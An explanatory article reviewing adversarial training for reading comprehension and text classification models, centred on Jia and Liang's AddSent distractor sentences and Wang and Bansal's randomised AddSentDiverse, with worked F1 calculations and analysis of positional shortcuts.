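# Adversarial training for reading comprehension models and text classifiers: what it gains and where it falls short

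## Reading comprehension, text classification and the idea of adversarial training

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. A program alters inputs until the model gets them wrong, producing what are called adversarial examples. The researcher pairs each one with the answer that people would still give, then trains the model on these pairs, usually together with the original data. The method comes from image recognition, where an alteration can be too faint for anyone to see. Most of the problems with adversarial training for language arise because text can't be altered so faintly. A word either changes or stays the same, and changing it may change the meaning.

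*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) lists attempts at adversarial training in machine translation, grammatical tagging and several other language tasks. Reading comprehension and text classification are useful to compare because the usual attacks on them exploit opposite weaknesses.

### The two tasks

In extractive reading comprehension, a model receives a passage and a question and must mark the stretch of text (the span) that answers the question. Any span in the passage is a candidate, because the model is not given a list of options. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard collection, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which contains 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*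 (Jia and Liang, 2017) includes an example from this dataset. In the passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The question is which quarterback was 38 in that game, and the answer is "John Elway".

Suppose a model marks "John Elway Broncos" instead. On the strict measure, exact match, it gets nothing. The usual measure, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Two of the three predicted words belong to the correct answer, so precision is 2/3. Both words of the correct answer appear in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

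$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

Rajpurkar and colleagues' scoring ignores punctuation and articles. If a question has answers from several people, it takes the best match among them, then averages over all questions. Human answers scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and most of the mismatches came from inessential extra words. F1 is therefore the fairer measure, though a drop in F1 can reflect both wrong answers and merely inexact ones.

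Text classification has an easier format, since the model picks one label from a short fixed list. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) uses four datasets that appear throughout this literature. The sizes given are those used in its experiments.

| Dataset | What the classifier reads | Labels | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | a film review | positive, negative | 20,000 | 25,000 |
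| Rotten Tomatoes (MR) | one sentence from a film review | positive, negative | 8,500 | 1,000 |
| Yelp | a customer's review of a restaurant, bar, doctor and so on | positive, negative | 30,000 | 38,000 |
| SNLI | a pair of sentences | entailment, neutral, contradiction | 550,000 | 10,000 |

The first three are sentiment tasks. Researchers usually credit the Rotten Tomatoes sentences to Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, and the Yelp set to Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*. Yelp's customers give star ratings. *On the rate of convergence of a classifier based on a Transformer* (2021) describes the two-label version, in which one and two stars become negative and four and five become positive.

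To build SNLI, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) showed workers photo captions and asked them to write, for each one, a sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their sample answers were that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction). Four more people then labelled about a tenth of the pairs. All five labels agreed on 58% of those pairs, and on 2% no label won three votes. The correct answers that adversarial training relies on are therefore somewhat uncertain in SNLI even before anyone alters a word.

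### From images to a min-max problem

Adversarial training developed in image classification between 2013 and 2017. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's prediction by altering an image in ways a person could hardly perceive, and they coined the term "adversarial examples" for the altered images. They also trained a small network on a mix of ordinary data and continually updated adversarial examples. This brought its error on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, below 1.2%, against roughly 1.3% for the best conventional method, but only when they also perturbed the outputs of the network's layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search for each example with a single step that computes the gradient of the loss (how the model's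 error measure responds to each pixel) and moves every pixel by the same small amount, ε, in the direction that raises the loss. This step was fast enough to repeat throughout training, and it cut one network's error on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used many small steps instead of one. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs.

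Mądry and colleagues also put the whole enterprise into one formula, which in a notation that suits text reads

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input with correct answer y, drawn from the data D. θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which is high when the model is wrong. The perturbation set S(x) contains all the altered versions of x that the attacker may use. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the version of x with the highest loss. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses parameters that keep this worst-case loss as low as possible on average over the data. In practice the two steps alternate. The attack finds a damaging x′ for each example in a batch, the trainer takes an ordinary learning step on x′ with the answer y, and the attack starts again on the slightly changed model.

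If the loss is low even for the worst member of S(x), no attack confined to S(x) can fool the model on that input. This guarantee does not extend beyond S(x), and it depends on having found the true worst case. If the search stops short, training minimises an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust their search for images, because it kept arriving at nearly the same loss from 100,000 random starting points around the same image. A rule-of-thumb search through words offers no such reassurance. Yoo and Qi accordingly replace the maximum in their objective with the attack itself. They minimise the loss on the original text plus the loss on whatever altered text their attack returns, with equal weight on both.

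The formula changes the input x but keeps the label y, which is questionable when x is a text. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a rule that copies the label from a nearby point. This rule is safe for images. An 8-bit image already discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to a change of that size. One of their best-known perturbations was about that small, but it still fooled the classifier because the tiny changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by ε × m × n, so the shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

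A language model also turns each word into a vector of numbers, so it has a gradient, which points in a direction that would raise the loss. But a small step in that direction ends at a point that corresponds to no word. To get back to a text, the attacker has to jump to an actual word, and words with neighbouring vectors can differ greatly in meaning. In the word vectors that Jia and Liang used, "NBC" lies close to "ABC", but swapping them would change the facts in a passage about television networks. Similarly, the caption about the two dogs entails "Two dogs are outdoors" but leaves "Two puppies are outdoors" only possible. A program that swapped "dogs" for "puppies" and copied the label would train the model on an error.

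Because words are discrete, attacks on text also take more computing time. An attacker has no smooth gradient to follow and has to try out words, and the number of combinations multiplies with each additional word in the text. Jia and Liang judged it infeasible to generate new adversarial examples at every training step when only slow attacks like these are available.

### Two opposite mistakes

Jia and Liang compare the sentence "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" with "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". Most of the words match, but the sentences describe different events involving different men. A model that treats the second sentence as the answer to a question about Tesla is overstable, because it relies on surface resemblance even though the meaning has changed. An image classifier fooled by an adversarial example is instead oversensitive, because it changes its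 prediction even though nothing that matters to a person has changed.

Attacks on classifiers mostly target oversensitivity. A word-substitution attack replaces words in a review with supposed synonyms until the predicted sentiment flips. Attacks on reading comprehension can instead target overstability, which requires no synonyms. Jia and Liang appended the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", generated by a procedure called AddSent, to the Super Bowl passage. The ensemble version of BiDAF, a well-known reading model of the time, had correctly answered "John Elway" before the change but answered "Jeff Dean" after it. The added sentence is a distractor, meaning that it resembles the question but does not answer it.

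In both cases the trainer keeps the original answer as the label, but the model has to learn opposite things to produce it. For the review, it must learn to ignore a change of wording and treat "film" and "movie" as interchangeable, so that its internal responses to the two texts converge. For the passage, it must learn to give weight to small differences in wording that it used to overlook, so that it can distinguish "Super Bowl XXXIII" from "Champ Bowl XXXIV" and Tesla from Tadakatsu.

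The tension is practical because both kinds of attack take replacement words from near neighbours among word vectors. Jia and Liang change names and numbers to near neighbours among ordinary word vectors because those neighbours mean something else. Yoo and Qi treat near neighbours as synonyms, using vectors that other researchers had adjusted to bring synonyms closer together. The adjustment helps, but a model that learned the general rule that neighbouring words are interchangeable would do worse at reading comprehension. Robustness to one kind of attack is therefore no reason to expect robustness to the other, and may even reduce it.

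### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test examples that a model gets right, or its average F1 on them. Adversarial accuracy is the same measure after an attack has altered the examples. Jia and Liang require that a person reading the altered example still judge the stated answer correct. If the alteration has changed the answer, a model that correctly changes its prediction is marked wrong.

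Work on classifiers more often reports the attack success rate, which is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. A lower rate means a more robust model. Yoo and Qi compute it from attacks on 1,000 randomly chosen test examples. If only examples that the model classifies correctly are attacked, the success rate can be easily converted to adversarial accuracy. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy that is fooled by half of the attacks has an adversarial accuracy of 45%. Each success rate is specific to one attack and its rules. Yoo and Qi attribute the low rates of their own attack to strict limits on which substitutions it may make, and a lower rate under stricter limits is not evidence of a more robust model.

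How robust a model appears depends even more on when the adversarial examples were made. A newly trained model can be tested on stored examples, which an earlier attack made against another model, or with a fresh attack, which takes more computation but searches for the new model's own weaknesses. Yoo and Qi ran both tests on IMDB reviews with BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. They took 1,000 texts with which TextFooler, a word-substitution attack, had fooled a normally trained BERT, and their adversarially trained BERT classified 93.96% of them correctly. When they ran TextFooler afresh against the adversarially trained model, it succeeded in 66.0% of its attempts, compared with 85.0% against the normally trained model, a much smaller improvement than the stored examples suggested.

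Part of the apparent improvement comes from selection. Every stored example is one that the old model failed, so the old model scores zero on them and almost any other model will look better. Jia and Liang's results show that this effect can be large even without adversarial training. Their AddAny attack searches for ten words to append to a passage, regardless of grammar, and it cut the single BiDAF model's F1 from 75.5 to 4.8. Match-LSTM, another reading model, scored 58.4 on the same altered passages, against 71.4 on the originals. Examples from AddSent, which fits its sentences much less closely to one model, lowered Match-LSTM's score about as much as BiDAF's. So the more closely an attack targets one model's particular weaknesses, the less useful its stored examples are for judging another model.

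A fresh attack is not automatically the harder test, though, because it can miss some of a model's weaknesses. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network made errors on 17.9% of the examples created against it, but on 19.6% of those created against its predecessor. The most likely explanation is that the attack's single gradient step no longer found the retrained network's weaknesses reliably.

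## Distractor sentences and the first attempt to train against them

Jia and Liang added sentences to passages because rewording the passages would often have changed the correct answer. With an added sentence, the correct answer stays correct as long as the new sentence does not contradict it. Each question then needs a sentence that resembles an answer without answering the question.

### How AddSent builds a distractor

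AddSent does this in four steps, which Jia and Liang illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. The program alters the question, so that a statement answering the altered question does not answer the original one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, an electronic dictionary of relations between words, and it replaces names and numbers with their near neighbours among word vectors. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign", which gives "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If no word changes, the program gives up and returns the passage unaltered.
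2. It picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the labels that standard software gives to names and parts of speech, and chose one fake answer for each by hand. A person's name always yields "Jeff Dean". The real answer in this example is a proper noun that the software did not recognise as any particular kind of name, and for that type the fake answer is "Central Park".
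3. About 50 handwritten grammatical rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers independently correct the statement, because the rules can produce clumsy English. Three more remove any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the correct answer.

AddSent appends each of the remaining sentences, at most five, to the passage separately, runs the model on every version and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A simpler variant, AddOneSent, picks one of the remaining sentences at random without running the model.

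Jia and Liang call their choice to put the distractor at the end "somewhat arbitrary". At the beginning, it would be where readers expect a topic sentence. In the middle, it might separate a pronoun from the name it refers to. The fixed position and the fixed list of fake answers did little harm while AddSent was only a test, but both became a problem when its output was used as training data.

AddAny, the attack that ignores grammar, starts with ten random common words and revises them one position at a time. At each position, it tries another 20 common words and every word of the question, and keeps whichever most lowers the model's expected F1. Expected F1 is the average F1 of all candidate answers, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. The search needs these probabilities because the F1 of the model's top answer changes only when that answer does, so most substitutions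 would appear to have no effect. A search can take thousands of model queries for one question. AddCommon runs the same search without the words of the question.

### The 2017 evaluation

Jia and Liang ran AddSent against sixteen published models on 1,000 randomly chosen questions from SQuAD's development set. Average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. They had developed the attack on only four of these models, the single and ensemble versions of BiDAF and Match-LSTM, but the average for the other twelve also fell, from 75.4 to 38.1. On the four development models, AddAny brought the average down to 6.7. AddCommon, which adds common words with no deliberate link to the question, still lowered it by nearly 30 points, to 46.1.

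Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly. The ensemble version of ReasoNet had the best clean score, 81.1, but fell to 39.4 under AddSent. The single version of Mnemonic Reader had a lower clean score, 78.5, but scored 46.6 under AddSent, the highest of any model. Jia and Liang suspected that one of its layers, which relates distant parts of the passage to each other, helped it gather the evidence for the correct answer, but they did not test this.

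The models' errors fit the diagnosis of overstability. Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four development models had answered exactly right before the attack and wrongly after it. In 96.6% of these failures, the model's wrong answer was a span from the inserted sentence.

The BiDAF ensemble also did better on short questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of those it still answered correctly, compared with 11.8% of those it now got wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question, which can remove most of the resemblance between a short question and its distractor. A long question keeps most of its words, so the distractor still closely resembles it. The ensemble did better, too, when the original passage repeated the question's wording. The passage contained a four-word sequence from the question in 41.5% of its successes and 21.0% of its failures.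 Both patterns are consistent with a model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question.

None of this would count against the models if the distractors also misled people. Jia and Liang showed each passage and question to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. People scored 92.6 on the original passages, 79.5 on AddSent and 89.2 on AddOneSent. Much of the drop on AddSent comes from how the attack selects its examples. For each question, AddSent counts only the worst result among up to five versions of the passage, and a different group of workers answered each version. People make occasional mistakes on any text, so the more groups answer a question, the more likely it is that at least one gets it wrong. If each group were right 92.6% of the time and the groups erred independently, three groups reading the same unaltered passage would all be right on only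 0.926³, or 79%, of the questions, which is about the AddSent score with no distractor at all. This calculation exaggerates the effect, because some questions are hard for everyone and so real errors are not independent.

AddOneSent is the fairer comparison because it gives people only one version of each passage, and so one chance to make a mistake. On it, people lost 3.4 points, while the sixteen models lost an average of 28.8. When people made mistakes after the attack, only 27.3% of their wrong answers came from the inserted sentence. Jia and Liang also read 100 of the BiDAF ensemble's failures and found one distractor that could pass as a real answer to the question. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", which barely changed the meaning.

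Later models did better on ordinary questions, but distractors still lowered their scores. *QANet* (Yu, Dohan and colleagues, 2018) reported an F1 of 84.6 on SQuAD's test set but 45.2 under AddSent, slightly below Mnemonic Reader's score. *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a pretrained model with 110 million parameters, which scored 85.5% exact match on SQuAD and 68.9% on the AddSent data before any training on distractors.

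That second figure may overstate performance, because the public files of these examples can include passages with no distractor. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (Chen and Tanrikulu, 2024) reports distractors in 728 of the 1,787 entries in the AddOneSent file. A small ELECTRA model scored 62.7% on the whole file but about 45% on those 728.

Newer systems still have this weakness. The test set in *EXCISE* (2026) adds a single distractor to each medical question, which turns some correct answers into wrong ones. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a language model assigns a higher probability to any word that appears in its prompt, relevant or not, which could contribute to the weakness.

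### Retraining BiDAF

The obvious remedy was to train a model on distractors. Running all of AddSent on the training set would have meant paying crowdworkers to correct tens of thousands of sentences, so Jia and Liang ran only the first three steps, which produced one uncorrected distractor for each training example. They then trained one BiDAF model from scratch on the original examples and the altered copies together, and another on the original examples alone for comparison.

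This is a weak form of adversarial training. It skips the inner search of the min-max formula because the first three steps of AddSent don't query a model. Each passage had one distractor, which stayed the same throughout training.

Jia and Liang tested both models on ordinary passages, AddSent and a variant called AddSentMod. AddSentMod puts the distractor at the beginning of the passage and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean".

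| F1 on | BiDAF trained on original data | BiDAF trained on original data and raw distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passages | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

On AddSent alone, the training appears to work. It recovered 35.6 of the 41 points lost to the attack and lowered the score on ordinary passages by only 0.7 points. Crowdworkers had corrected the distractors in the test but not those in the training data, so the model had not merely learned to spot bad grammar.

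Most of this gain disappears on AddSentMod, where the retrained model scored 39.2, only 4.9 points above the ordinary BiDAF, which was trained without distractors. The ordinary BiDAF scored almost the same on both versions, so AddSentMod is not a harder attack in itself. The retrained model's drop from 70.4 to 39.2 must therefore come from its reliance on something in its training examples that AddSentMod removed.

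Jia and Liang's explanation is that the model had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Both habits would have helped in training, because the correct answer was never in the last sentence of an altered passage, and with only one fake answer per type, the same few strings appeared thousands of times and were nearly always wrong. A model that had learned to avoid "Jeff Dean" at the end of a passage could answer correctly without comparing the distractor with the question.

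### What the two changes can show

Jia and Liang wrote only that the result suggested such a shortcut, but others soon treated it as established. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, cite the experiment as showing that models overcome the attack by simply learning to ignore the last sentence.

Taken literally, that claim is hard to reconcile with the score on ordinary passages. Even if only a tenth of SQuAD's answers lay in the last sentence, a model that never used that sentence would lose seven or eight points of clean F1, whereas the retrained BiDAF lost 0.7. Training also still rewarded using the last sentence, because the data included the original passages, some of which have their answers there. More plausibly, the model learned a narrower rule, such as discounting the last sentence when it closely resembles the question or contains a fake answer familiar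 from training.

The experiment cannot identify the rule, because AddSentMod changes the position and the fake answers at the same time. At least four explanations predict the collapse equally well. They differ only in what they predict for tests that change one thing:

| What gives the distractor away | Moved to the front, same fake answers | Left at the end, new fake answers | Both changes (AddSentMod) |
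|---|---|---|---|
| Its position alone | model fooled | not fooled | model fooled |
| The fake answer alone | not fooled | model fooled | model fooled |
| Only the two together | model fooled | model fooled | model fooled |
| Either one by itself | not fooled | not fooled | model fooled |

So the 2017 result suggests that the training taught BiDAF to recognise patterns in AddSent's distractors much more than to read the question carefully. It doesn't show which pattern mattered.

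Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, ran one of the two missing tests. They used a stronger descendant of BiDAF and made AddSent examples 20% of its training data. The trained model scored 79.55 on AddSent, 51.96 when only the distractor's position changed, to the front, and 46.85 on AddSentMod, which also uses new fake answers. Without adversarial training, the same model scored between 41 and 43 on all three. The training therefore added 37.1 points on AddSent, 10.5 with the distractor at the front and 4.9 on AddSentMod.

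Just moving the distractor removed about 70% of the benefit. This is strong evidence against the explanations that the model recognized distractors by the fake answer alone or that either clue was enough, because such a model would have handled a familiar fake answer in a new position. The fake answers did play some part, since changing them lowered the score by another five or six points. It is still unclear whether position works as a clue by itself or mainly in combination with a familiar fake answer. Testing this would require new fake answers at the end of the passage, which none of Wang and Bansal's test sets has. Their model and share of adversarial examples also differed from those in the 2017 experiment, so the proportions may not hold for the original BiDAF.

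In both experiments, the gain on AddSentMod was 4.9 points. This is probably the best available estimate of how much the training improved reading in general, but it may be too high, because AddSentMod still builds its sentences with the same rules and a model could have learned to recognise their style. Jia and Liang concluded that training on distractors would work only if the model could not overfit the attack. Wang and Bansal tried to meet that condition by varying the distractors.

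## Wang and Bansal's varied distractors

Wang and Bansal's AddSentDiverse is a version of AddSent that puts the distractor at a random place in the passage instead of at the end. It also draws the fake answer at random from all the answers in SQuAD's training set that have the same type as the correct one, instead of using a fixed list. Otherwise it builds the distractor as AddSent does.

### Building a training example

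One of Jia and Liang's examples is the SQuAD question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?" In the three-sentence passage, Tesla's uncles pay for him to leave Gospić for Prague, where he arrives too late to enrol at the university but attends lectures there anyway. The answer is "Prague".

The program first alters the question, replacing Tesla and the year with near neighbours: "What city did Tadakatsu move to in 1881?" AddSent would now supply "Chicago", as it does for every location. AddSentDiverse picks a location at random from the training answers instead. Suppose it picks Lisbon. The statement becomes "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Lisbon in 1881." A three-sentence passage has four places where a new sentence can go, and the program picks one of those at random too. If it picks the second, the model trains on a passage that runs as follows:

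1. Tesla's uncles pay for him to leave Gospić for Prague.
2. Tadakatsu moved to the city of Lisbon in 1881.
3. Unfortunately, he arrives too late to enrol at the university.
4. Tesla attends lectures there anyway.

The label is still "Prague", but "he" in the third sentence now seems to mean Tadakatsu. Jia and Liang avoided the middle of the passage because of this kind of damage. It does no harm here because the answer comes earlier. If the question had been about what happened when Tesla arrived, the passage would no longer clearly support the labelled answer. Wang and Bansal don't report how many such cases there are.

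The random draw also has a weakness because the types are broad. Maharana and Bansal (2020) give an example in *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*. For a question about which county is developing its business centre, an AddSentDiverse distractor is "The county of Switzerland is developing its art periphery." A model might reject that sentence because Switzerland is not a county, without detecting that the sentence is about the wrong thing.

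### Why a random position gives little away

Placing the distractor at random avoids creating a rule about where the correct answer can't be. Suppose a passage has n sentences and the answer is in sentence a. The distractor can go in any of n + 1 places, a of which come before the answer's sentence. If all places are equally likely, the answer's sentence moves down by one with probability a/(n + 1) and otherwise stays where it was.

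Suppose also that answers were evenly spread to begin with, so that each sentence held the answer with probability 1/n. After the insertion, the answer can be in sentence k for two reasons. Either it was there already and the distractor went in after it, or it was in sentence k − 1 and the distractor pushed it down:

$$P(X' = k) = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{n+1-k}{n+1} + \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{k-1}{n+1} = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

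An even spread over n sentences becomes an even spread over n + 1.

Real answers are less evenly spread. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) found that 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training answers, or 32%, were in the first sentence. If that share holds for five-sentence passages, inserting a distractor at random lowers it to 27%, because the first sentence moves only when the distractor is placed before it. Always inserting the distractor at the front would lower the share to zero. Wang and Bansal plotted the distributions of answer positions for the whole training set and found that random insertion left them almost unchanged.

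Reading models learn to rely on the answer's position when the training data allow it. Ko and colleagues trained BERT only on questions whose answers were in the first sentence of the passage, and it scored an F1 of 37.48 on the ordinary development set. Training on the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 85.06. The researchers then shuffled the sentences within each first-sentence passage, which moved the answers to varied positions but often left the text incoherent. BERT trained on the shuffled passages scored 81.90. Here, too, breaking the link between position and answer mattered far more than keeping the passage coherent.

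### The main experiment

Wang and Bansal used BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo. Self-attention is a layer that relates each part of the passage to the others, and ELMo is a pretrained language model that gives each word a vector based on the sentence around it. In January 2018, this combination ranked third among single models on the SQuAD leaderboard.

They trained it three times: on SQuAD alone, on SQuAD with AddSent examples, and on SQuAD with AddSentDiverse examples. In the second and third runs, adversarial examples made up 20% of the data, a much smaller share than in Jia and Liang's experiment. This meant adding roughly 22,000 altered passages to the 87,600 originals.

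Wang and Bansal then tested each model on the ordinary test set and four adversarial ones: AddSent, AddSentMod, AddSentPrepend, and AddSentRandom. AddSentPrepend only moves AddSent's distractor to the front of the passage, while AddSentRandom puts it in a random place. As in the original AddSent test, scores on all four adversarial sets count only the model's worst result among several versions of each passage.

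| F1 after training on | Ordinary passages | AddSent | AddSentPrepend | AddSentRandom | AddSentMod | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 | 50.20 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 | 64.23 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 | 78.19 |

On AddSent itself, models trained on AddSent still score 2.6 points higher than those trained on varied distractors. We would expect this if the model uses position as a clue, because position always identifies the distractor in that test. Testing only on AddSent would therefore have suggested that varying the distractors slightly hurt performance.

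On the other three adversarial sets the order reverses, with a margin of 30 points on AddSentMod. The model trained on AddSentDiverse scores nearly the same wherever the distractor is placed and whichever fake answers it contains, with only 1.4 points between its best and worst adversarial results. AddSentRandom is probably the most informative of the four sets, as Wang and Bansal point out, because no rule about position can work on it. On that set, 77.0% of the AddSent-trained model's wrong answers were spans from the distractor, which shows that it had not learned to tell distractors from answers in general.

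Both kinds of adversarial training cost something on ordinary passages, 0.89 points for AddSent and 1.16 for AddSentDiverse.

### Position and fake answers, tested separately

AddSentDiverse changes two things, so its success does not show which change mattered. Wang and Bansal therefore trained more models on versions of AddSentDiverse that differed only in where the distractor was placed, and tested each model with the distractor at the end and at the front.

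| Position of the distractor in training | F1, distractor at the end (AddSent) | F1, distractor at the front (AddSentPrepend) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.22 | 79.81 |
| Last | 79.54 | 51.96 |
| Middle | 74.74 | 74.33 |
| Random | 76.33 | 77.38 |
| Third sentence | 75.47 | 72.79 |
| Sixth sentence | 77.73 | 64.42 |

A model trained with the distractor always at the end of the passage lost 27.6 points when tested with it at the front. A model trained with it always at the front lost 19.6 points when tested with it at the end.

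The AddSent results left open whether position could work as a clue without a familiar fake answer. The model in the "last" row trained on varied fake answers, so it had no fixed list to learn, but it still failed when the distractor moved, so position alone was evidently enough. This conclusion calls for some caution because the model's two scores match those of the AddSent-trained model in the main experiment to within 0.01 points, which is surprisingly close for two separately trained networks. Either varying the fake answers made no difference here, or the same model appears in both tables.

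Wang and Bansal tested the effect of varying the fake answers by comparing two models on AddSentPrepend and AddSentMod, two test sets that differ only in their fake answers. The model trained on a fixed list of fake answers scored 77.37 on the first and 73.65 on the second, a loss of 3.7 points. The model trained on varied fake answers scored 77.45 and 77.06, a loss of 0.4. Using a fixed list hurt performance, but far less than always putting the distractor in the same position.

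### Predicting which sentence a model will suspect

The appendix to Wang and Bansal's paper offers a simple account of the position effect. Let X be the distractor's position in the training passages counted from the front, and Y its position counted from the back, with the last sentence as zero. A model that reads in both directions can learn how often each value occurs. When it meets a new passage of n sentences, its suspicion that sentence a is the distractor is then

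$$P_{s_a} = P(X = a) + P(Y = n - a)$$

Wang and Bansal call this a probability, but it is better read as a score because the sum can exceed 1. Ideally, the score would be the same for every sentence.

Suppose, for example, that the training passages are equally likely to have four, five or six sentences, including the distractor, and that the test passage has five. If the distractor always came last in training, Y was always 0, and X was 4, 5 or 6 a third of the time each. The fifth sentence of the test passage then scores 1/3 + 1, the fourth scores 1/3, and the first three score 0.

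| Position in training | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Sentence 4 | Sentence 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Always third | 0 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

Placing distractors at random is close to ideal. A distractor at the front fools the model trained with distractors in the last sentence, because that training didn't teach it to ignore the first sentence. The model trained with distractors in the middle did equally well with distractors at either end, but slightly worse than the model trained with random placement, because middle placement does too little to teach a model to ignore distractors in the first and last sentences.

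Wang and Bansal used the formula to make two predictions and then trained models to check them. In the data they call InsFront-3, the distractor is always the third sentence. Given the lengths of SQuAD passages, the formula predicts that the model will be slightly more likely to discount sentences near the end, so it should do slightly better with the distractor at the end than at the front. In InsFront-6, the distractor is always the sixth sentence. Many SQuAD passages are so short that this is at or near the end, so the advantage should be much larger. Both predictions held. The InsFront-3 model scored 75.47 with the distractor at the end and 72.79 with it at the front, a gap of 2.7 points. The InsFront-6 model scored 77.73 and 64.42, a gap of 13.3 points.

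The predictions covered only direction and rough size, though, and these models clearly learned more than position. Neither was trained with distractors at the front, yet both scored far higher there than the model without adversarial training, which scored 41.46. The model trained with distractors as the last sentence had no training with them at the front either, and it scored only 51.96. This is probably because a network can easily detect the end of a passage but has to count to find the third or sixth sentence. The harder a positional rule is to apply, the more a model gains from using the content.

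### Adding synonyms and antonyms

Even when the model could no longer rely on position or fake answers as cues, it scored 6.5 points lower on AddSent than on ordinary passages. Wang and Bansal suspected that its word vectors were the cause. These vectors are learned from the contexts in which words occur. Antonyms occur in similar contexts, so words that AddSent swaps, such as "domestic" and "foreign", have similar vectors.

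Wang and Bansal used WordNet to give the model two extra inputs for every word. For a word in the question, one input indicates whether the passage contains a synonym and the other whether it contains an antonym. Words in the passage get the same two inputs with respect to the question. If the question is about "domestic" distribution and a distractor contains "foreign" distribution, the antonym input marks both "domestic" and "foreign".

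| Model and training data | Ordinary passages | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| No marks, SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 |
| No marks, SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 |
| Synonym and antonym marks, SQuAD only | 84.62 | 44.60 |
| Synonym and antonym marks, SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 84.49 | 78.91 |

Wang and Bansal conclude that the marks make the model more robust only in combination with adversarial training. They argue that ordinary SQuAD contains too few misleading sentences to teach a model how to use antonym marks. The explanation is reasonable, but the AddSent scores don't support it. The marks added about as much without adversarial training (2.15 points) as with it (1.96 points).

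Without adversarial training, the marks did not improve the score on ordinary passages. With it, they raised the score from 83.49 to 84.49, recovering 1.00 of the 1.16 points lost to the training. Wang and Bansal argue that a model without the marks has to rely on statistical correlations to reject distractors, whereas a model with them can use the meanings of the words. Presumably the correlations sometimes lead the model to reject a correct answer in an ordinary passage.

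The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so it is unclear whether a one-point difference is meaningful. Two of its tables give different AddSent scores for random placement, 76.95 and 76.33, even though the training recipe seems to be the same. Chance in training may therefore account for at least half a point.

Other work with linguistic knowledge gives the idea partial support. In *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization*, Zhou, Huang and Zhu (2019) trained Mnemonic Reader on a mix of ordinary questions, adversarial examples that changed the meaning, and adversarial examples that only replaced words with synonyms. Its F1 on ordinary questions was 69.3. Adding inputs that describe each word by itself, such as its part of speech, raised this to 71.8 but lowered F1 on the meaning-changing examples from 69.0 to 65.6. Zhou and colleagues' own method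 compares each word in the question with a word in the sentence containing a candidate answer, and adjusts the answer's probability if the two conflict. It scored 72.8 on ordinary questions and 72.4 on the meaning-changing ones. Wang and Bansal's marks are a crude version of this comparison, since they record a relation between the question and the passage. But a mark on a question word doesn't record which sentence of the passage the relation comes from.

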